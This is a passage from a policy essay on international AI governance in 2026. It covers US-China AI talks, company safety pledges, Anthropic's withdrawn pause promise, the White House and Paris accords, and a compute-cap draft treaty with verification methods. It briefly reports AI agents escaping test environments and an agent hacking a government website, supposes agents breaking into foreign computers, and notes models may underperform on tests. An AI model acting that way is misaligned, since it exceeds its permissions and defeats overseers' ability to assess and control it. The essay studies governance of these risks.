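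Nuclear powers have resisted going further. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. An expert commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, but the A Coruña text left this out. RSIS considers both results unsurprising, since nuclear powers do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. The Lima statement was easier to accept because each government could decide for itself what the statement required.

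It is not known for certain whether either country has kept the promise, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret that any state operates and the two leaders arranged no way to check.

### An incident channel and an unwritten understanding

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The US calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and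 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

By 11 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said they were still establishing the warning channel, so it had no record to judge.

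Klyman and Piliero had proposed this kind of warning two years earlier. It could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, because China might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. Such an incident would also test the norm, because to send the warning, the US government would have to be willing to admit to its main rival that an American company had lost control of its system, perhaps while the company was still trying to stop it.

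Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

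Bessent described the agreement's scope in two different ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. For decades, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The first wording might forbid using them in that way, while the second would restrict little except the start of a campaign. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

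Both governments continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. Neither step contradicts the understanding, which Bessent insisted had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two leaders could agree on it.

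The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is weaker because only one side has described its military content.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, which became China's best-known developer the following winter, did not sign.

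Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks from its most advanced models it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. As written, this is the strictest promise that a large group of AI companies has made together, because it covers building models as well as using them. However, each company sets its own level and may later change it.

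About twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy by the deadline or soon after, and none of them was Chinese. xAI published a draft, promised a finished version within three months and took about six. Publishing a policy was one of the easiest things the companies had agreed to do, so the missed deadlines are a bad sign for the harder commitments.

Disputes over compliance have also been hard to settle. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google maintained that it had kept them. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing after a release, and nobody is designated to judge compliance.

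In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such change publicly. The exception made OpenAI's restraint partly conditional on what its competitors did, much as reservations to the Geneva Protocol had made states' restraint conditional on what other states did.

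### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise on its own in September 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and several published similar ones. This made Anthropic what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur.

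Anthropic removed the promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead offered public plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because other companies would soon develop a capability that one company held back. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise to pause. Such a promise matters most when rivals are close, since a company far ahead loses little by waiting. The new policy removed the promise when it would have been hard to keep.

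Under the Seoul commitments, Anthropic had also agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its own limits. The new policy is in tension with that commitment, but Anthropic sets the limits in its own policy, so nobody could easily prove a breach. Anthropic also did not have to give anyone notice of the change, whereas the United States had to give notice when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

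To its credit, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas a less open company might have kept the promise on its website and quietly ignored it. The episode is still the clearest evidence so far of how an informal limit on building AI fares under competition.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed reports of AI systems escaping their test environments. A week earlier, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

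The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

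The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is the closest the accord comes to a red line, but the word "unintended" limits it. A company could still deliberately build a model to hack, for example to test a customer's defences.

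*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. The accord has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and conceded that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day. No Chinese or European company signed. On the day of the signing, the government had not yet defined "super intelligence", and Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

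Seven weeks later OpenAI published its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyberattack. The results included work by outside evaluators, but they mainly measured what the model could do. An auditor under the accord has to check whether the company's controls work, which requires more access to the company and is likely to embarrass it more if they fail. A better test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a valuable release, and outsiders may learn of the fault only if the company chooses to publish the report.

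### The call by 22 leaders and the meeting in Paris

On 21 September, a week before the White House accord, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at launch, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

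The leaders want developers to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a system crosses a defined threshold. The statement does not define any threshold. Like the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, it calls on governments to agree on limits but leaves them to negotiate what those limits are.

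Almost all of the most capable models come from two countries whose leaders did not sign. For most of the signatories, the statement mainly calls for restraint by foreign companies. They could still be sincere, because an accident would harm their citizens too. But the statement is poor evidence of what these governments would accept if they had leading AI companies of their own.

France soon took up much of the same programme. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video, for talks that ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The heads of government of Britain, Canada, Japan and several smaller countries took part, as did the American treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments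 and the 22 leaders' statement as groundwork.

Developers promised in Paris to tell the public about their models' known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm. Everyone agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. If the signatories build the repository, outsiders could at least see which companies contribute to it.

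OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. He now argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX). If a large market such as the European Union required this, refusing to sign would become expensive, but the pledge would barely be voluntary.

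### The UN Secretary-General's deadline

António Guterres made the most ambitious request of the autumn on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

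The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarises the speech, in which he also said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, a subject on which governments had just set themselves a deadline of 2028.

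A Secretary-General can propose a deadline but cannot impose one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on funding AI in poorer countries, where many governments worry as much about being left behind as about dangerous models. A framework that did not address their fear of being left behind would struggle to win their votes, much as the Convention needed Article X to give them a benefit.

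The American position is unclear. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. After Shenzhen he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd records. He may be willing to deal with China directly while rejecting anything the UN would run. In that case the year could pass without a framework even if talks between the two countries went well.

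### Shared expectations or only declarations?

A norm in the strict sense requires states to expect certain behaviour from each other, and the number of declarations does not show that they do. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at a third of the world's states, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members. The Political Declaration came close with 54 supporters in March 2024, as did the Seoul military text with a little over 60, but the A Coruña text then reached only 45. Summit communiqués are a rough measure of what states believe, but support has not spread in the way the theory describes for a successful norm.

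The table compares the pledges by what they rule out and how anyone would know.

| Pledge | Clearest thing it rules out | Can outsiders check? | Costly test so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI outside a human chain of command | Hardly | None that outsiders could see |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No | None that outsiders could see |
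| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Models above a company's own risk limit | Partly, from published policies | Missed deadlines, weakened policies |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Training that outruns its safeguards | Partly | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | Models that hack in unintended ways | Only if companies publish audits | Too early |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | Major military operations without a human | No | Too early |
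| Paris Call, 2026 | Models with no way to shut them down | Partly, if the repository appears | Too early |

Of the informal norms on AI, human control over the use of force comes closest to a shared expectation. Two American presidents of different parties have affirmed some version of it with Xi, and no major government openly claims the right to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Even an administration that rejects most AI regulation wanted credit for the Shenzhen understanding. But as with the taboo on germ weapons, it is hard to separate the norm's effect from that of self-interest, because leaders have their own reasons for not handing such decisions to a machine.

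The expectation that developers should test dangerous models and let outsiders examine them is newer and less secure. It appears in the Seoul commitments, the White House accord, the leaders' statement and the Paris Call. Companies that fall short usually claim that they have complied or promise to do better, which suggests that they recognise a standard. But companies in Paris were still promising to publish known risks more than two years after most of the leading developers had promised something similar in Seoul, a sign that the norm has not yet become routine.

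There is no comparable expectation that anyone will refrain from building a dangerous capability. Only the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's old policy included a promise to refrain, and under both, the companies decided when it applied.

### Was weak content the price of speed?

Governments and companies produced six agreements or appeals in the nine weeks from 21 September to 23 November 2026. American and Soviet negotiators had needed about four months for the text of the Convention alone. Informal methods were faster, but none of the six published texts or accounts defines a capability that would trigger action or sets a penalty for breaking a promise, the parts that usually take longest to negotiate.

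Speed is only part of the explanation. The A Coruña text came about 17 months after the previous summit and was still mild. The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than twelve years without producing a binding rule. The Seoul commitments were agreed fairly quickly, yet they contained a promise not to build.

The weak wording seems to have done more to attract signatures than to make the norms last. The Political Declaration lost its sentence on nuclear weapons before most of its supporters endorsed it, and the A Coruña text attracted fewer states when it became slightly more specific. Companies accepted strict wording in Seoul because they kept the power to interpret it. Anthropic's promise to pause needed no other signatures, so it could be strict from the start, and it lasted 29 months.

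## What would a binding AI treaty add, and can a norm lead to one?

Companies and governments have kept the power to interpret, weaken or drop nearly every pledge they have made on AI since 2023. A treaty could take some of that power away by setting the same limits for everyone, requiring governments to enforce them on private developers, and letting foreign inspectors check compliance. Governments have not begun to negotiate such a treaty on dangerous capabilities, so the most detailed proposals come from campaigners and researchers.

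### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement. Two non-profits, CeSIA and The Future Society, run the campaign. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which had joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation.

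The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none. One would forbid AI systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. Another would forbid systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The campaign also cites company policies as early versions of red lines, including OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, although its *Path to Astra* places the model at the Critical level for cyberattack. The rule thus allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, whereas the campaign defines a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

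The campaign cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which it dates to the worst years of the Cold War, as evidence that states can cooperate even when they distrust each other. Soon after the launch, a critic objected that the Convention had no verification and that the Soviet Union had expanded its weapons programme after signing. One of the organisers replied that they knew this history and had therefore called for verification and enforcement. He suggested an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign later added the Chemical Weapons Convention to its list of precedents and noted that that treaty's inspectors had overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. In July 2026 the list still did not mention the Soviet breach.

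This is a fair reply, but it weakens the example. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals can agree on a ban without inspectors, but its members have since failed to add them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for what the campaign wants, but it took 17 years to negotiate and bring into force, while the campaign allowed 15 months.

By late November 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding red lines. The campaign for red lines had also described an easier target for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. The 22 leaders who called for control of frontier models in September came closest to this, but they only asked UN members to explore a new institution. On 23 November, António Guterres asked for a framework within another year.

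### A draft treaty based on computing power

One of the most detailed drafts comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

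The 2025 draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, and developers cannot reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do. Scher and colleagues therefore limit computing instead. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

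| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Developers already exceed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not train larger ones.

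To prevent secret training, the draft would also require owners to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The number 16 follows from the computing limits. An H100 working at a realistic pace performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of the same chips would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

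Better algorithms would undermine this arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would need a twenty-seventh as much, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 27 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such a ban would also be hard to negotiate, since the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention dropped a far narrower one, on research aimed at producing weapons.

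Supporters of informal norms argue that treaties cannot keep up with AI. The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by letting the head of its technical body change the computing limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China confirmed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes than for amendments. A binding treaty can therefore include numerical limits that officials can revise quickly, as long as its members agree to this in advance.

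The draft is outdated in a more serious way. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they did not think running existing models was likely to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every attempt, and OpenAI rated it High for automating AI research. The draft's training limits would prevent larger successors but would allow Astra to stay in service.

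### Inspections, vetoes and force

The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites, at first by on-site inspectors. For undeclared sites, any member could request a challenge inspection. If an executive council approved the request by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself.

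Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Their draft is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation of its own laboratories.

Another version of the institute's text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids the problem. Its council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection. The United States and China would probably find the first version easier to accept, because the second would let other countries send inspectors to sites that either wanted to keep closed.

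Even under the first version, both powers would use their own satellites and spies, and they would receive everything the technical body learned. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This seems a sensible lesson from Biopreparat, whose purpose became clear only after one of its directors defected.

Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft would allow such attacks even in countries that never joined, although its members can give up only their own right to object. It cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense.

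The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets strict terms for withdrawal. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice, twice what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and first surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. But a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, but do not include them in the draft.

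### A framework convention with protocols

Governments could also start with a much vaguer treaty and add detailed rules later. Villalobos and Maas examine this option, known as a framework convention, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. The first treaty states a goal, commits its members to general duties and sets up a regular conference and a secretariat. The members then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with precise rules. A framework convention on AI might require its members to reduce the risks from advanced systems, while a protocol would set out the tests for dangerous models.

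Villalobos and Maas think a treaty might bring countries with different concerns into one system. Rich countries might join for its safety rules and poorer ones for a promise to share the benefits of AI. Members could also wait to write detailed rules until they understood the technology better.

The main drawback is delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two main protocols to the convention on biodiversity took 10 and 21 years. The main exception is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which took effect within four months of its parent convention. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and they were already developing substitutes, whereas the most capable AI has no obvious substitute.

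The history of biological weapons is discouraging as well. The Convention's members failed to add verification in a later protocol, and the chemical weapons treaty they promised to negotiate took almost 21 years to open for signature.

Villalobos and Maas recognise these dangers and suggest a hybrid. The first treaty would contain firm bans where states already agree and vague duties elsewhere. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and set up at least basic verification from the start. Members could also make access to their markets depend on compliance. The deadlines are the least convincing part, because a treaty can oblige governments to negotiate but not make them agree. WHO members missed their own deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

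The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for national security, defence, private companies and work done before a system goes into use. Those exceptions cover most of what worries people about dangerous capabilities.

### What outsiders could check

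AI developers need physical equipment that inspectors could count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track new chips from a few factories to data centres. They have no comparable way to track bacteria, which anyone with a sample can grow.

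The table draws mainly on the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| What to check | How | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres with 10,000 chips or more | Satellite images, power lines, waste heat | The building looks the same whatever its computers do |
| Groups of fewer than 100 chips | Sales records, interviews, informers | Owners can hide them fairly easily |
| New chips | Monitoring of factories and sales | Older and smuggled chips are already in circulation |
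| Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Inspectors, slower cables, repeating a sample of the work | The best technical tools are years away |
| Forbidden research | Interviews, auditors inside companies | A few people with ordinary computers could do some of it |
| What a finished model can do | Tests | The model may underperform on purpose |

Inspectors could require slower cables between a data centre's chips. The data centre could still run a chatbot but would have difficulty training a new one, because chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could also ask the operator what each chip had been used for, repeat some of the work and compare the results. Both methods depend on how developers train models today.

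Smuggled chips leave a serious gap in monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even the lower figure is more than 6,000 times the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much help they need from the country being monitored. That country can do little to stop satellites and other remote sensing. Inspections need its permission, and monitoring devices on chips require hardware rules to be in place before anyone suspects a breach. The timing of an agreement therefore matters, because governments cannot install such devices in a rival's data centres once they distrust it.

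Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares possible methods by their effectiveness, false alarms, cost, speed and risk to secrets, and draws on interviews with 18 experts. It describes six layers of verification. A cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. Some layers rely on the chips or on devices attached to them, and others on people such as whistleblowers. Much of the hardware does not yet exist or still needs thorough testing.

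In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil and colleagues also studied earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, including short-notice inspections, and a balance between openness and secrecy. It would also have to take account of the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. They expect governments to tolerate more intrusive checks if they see a greater danger. The failed biological protocol of 2001 fits this expectation, because American officials thought its inspections would put secrets at risk for little gain.

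Limits on computing power suit some dangerous capabilities much better than others. Automated AI research comes from the largest models, which need the largest and most visible data centres. Specialised models for designing pathogens can be small enough to escape every limit in the draft. Nuclear powers would be most reluctant to give up automated research and could most easily give up AI for designing pathogens, so outsiders would find it hardest to check the promise that governments are most likely to make.

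### Do treaties achieve what they set out to do?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*PNAS*, 2022), Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

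Enforcement was the only treaty feature that seemed able to improve results in those other fields. This supports the campaigners who want an AI treaty with penalties and counts against one modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, as Downs and colleagues' argument would suggest. In that case, treaties with enforcement would have had better results partly because they were easier to keep.

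The average also combines very different treaties, only some of them about security. A weapons treaty's effect is harder to measure than a trade deal's effect on tariffs, because researchers can hardly count the secret weapons programmes that governments decided not to start.

Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties worked more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slower legal processes. If this is right, a treaty works partly by strengthening a norm. Without enforcement, it may add little to a public pledge signed by the same governments. The Biological Weapons Convention did add a ban on possession and a duty to pass national laws, but neither stopped the Soviet Union from continuing its biological weapons program.

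Trade restrictions are one possible way to enforce an AI treaty. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals it banned. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could buy AI chips and run approved systems, but would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or China, which has begun to make its own.

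### The case against a treaty

Sceptics of arms control often argue that honest governments keep treaties and dishonest ones exploit them, which is mainly an objection to treaties without inspections. After 1972 the United States had no offensive biological programme while the Soviet Union built a huge one. But the treaty did not deprive the United States of weapons it wanted, because Nixon had given them up before there was a treaty and did not want them back. The objection is stronger for AI, because an honest government would give up something it valued.

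Inspections also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets, burden industry and forgo useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought the chance was one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the plan. Experts disagree widely about the probability, and changing the treaty's design would not resolve that disagreement.

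The draft would also give governments new powers to locate chips, monitor training and track researchers, which an authoritarian government might abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a worse threat to freedom, but this will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. They also suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards.

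Other opponents would rather build defences, as people do against ordinary computer viruses. In cybersecurity, defence may well win in the long run, since the same AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. But Scher and colleagues worry about the period before hospitals and power companies have made the repairs, and they doubt that defences could ever keep up with engineered diseases.

A more moderate view is that a new agreement is premature and that governments should amend existing ones. This has advantages for pathogens, because the members of the Biological Weapons Convention can clarify the treaty without formally amending it, as they did in 1996 over the use of biological weapons. At the review conference due in 2027, they could likewise state that the duty to prevent private weapons work extends to AI models that give substantial help with it. Such a statement would not need new ratifications,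 but it would need consensus, which Russia or Iran could withhold.

Governments have much less to amend for the other two capabilities, because no arms treaty limits what a state's cyber forces may possess or mentions automated research. Waiting also carries a risk that it did not carry in 1969, because every year adds more chips, more capable models and more copies that nobody can withdraw. Governments do not yet know which limits to write down, as sceptics rightly point out, but they could still start work on inspections, since inspectors would need to know where the chips are under almost any set of limits.

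### Could a renunciation come first?

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty followed in 1972. Some people hope AI will follow the same sequence, but Nixon's decision helped a negotiation that had already begun. Britain had published a full draft treaty before his announcement, and the Soviet Union did not accept a separate biological treaty until 16 months after it. Researchers have drafted AI treaties, but no major power has put one forward as its own.

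An American president could renounce some uses of AI without asking Congress. Scher and colleagues imagine a first stage in which the American and Chinese leaders declare that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Either leader could make the promise alone. But armed forces value these attacks far more than American generals valued biological weapons, and an attacker can often shift the blame to criminals or another country. A president could more easily promise that no government laboratory would use AI to design biological weapons. The Convention already forbids that, though, and the promise would not resolve the old uncertainty about defensive research.

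A president would probably need a law from Congress to give up the models that private companies build, which would make the decision much slower than a renunciation by the president alone. China's government has more direct control over its companies, but foreigners would find it harder to confirm that the companies had complied.

Giving up a dangerous AI capability would also be hard to prove. Soviet visitors could walk through the abandoned American weapons sites in 1991, but a company that deleted a model could not prove that no copy remained, and it could train another if it kept its chips and staff.

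Companies can renounce their own work, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they will not keep a unilateral promise to stop when competition is close. A company could instead promise to stop if its main rivals did the same. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for industry-wide limits is close to this. Each company would need to know whether the others had stopped, and competitors are unlikely to take each other's word for it, so a conditional promise would need much of a treaty's inspection system.

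### Pledges that led to treaties and pledges that did not

The best precedent for a gradual route may be Cold War arms control in Europe. In the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In 1986 they lowered the threshold and allowed inspections on the ground, still without a treaty. In 1990 they signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe and sent inspectors to count them. The process took 15 years and depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who was much more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit inspectors.

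A pledge on trade in dangerous chemicals developed in a similar way. From 1989 exporters followed a voluntary UN procedure under which importing countries could refuse certain pesticides and industrial chemicals. When governments turned the procedure into a treaty in 1998, officials had years of experience with its forms and lists and knew roughly what the rules would cost.

Nuclear testing is a mixed precedent. The Soviet Union, France and the United States each suspended tests in 1991 or 1992, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1996. Supporters of a renunciation hope for the same sequence. But the treaty has never entered into force, so the restraint still depends on decisions that each government can reverse.

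In other cases a pledge took the place of a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings. Almost every government opposed cloning to produce babies, but the United States and others also wanted to ban it for medical research. The UN General Assembly could not agree on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, and no treaty has followed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists this declaration among its successful precedents, although governments adopted it after giving up on a binding ban. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have likewise exchanged voluntary declarations since the 1980s without agreeing to verify them.

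These cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pledges in Europe and the chemicals trade gave officials regular work and information they could check. The cloning declaration gave them neither, and it hid a disagreement about what to ban. The biological declarations supplied information, but governments kept most of it from the public and nobody was responsible for checking it.

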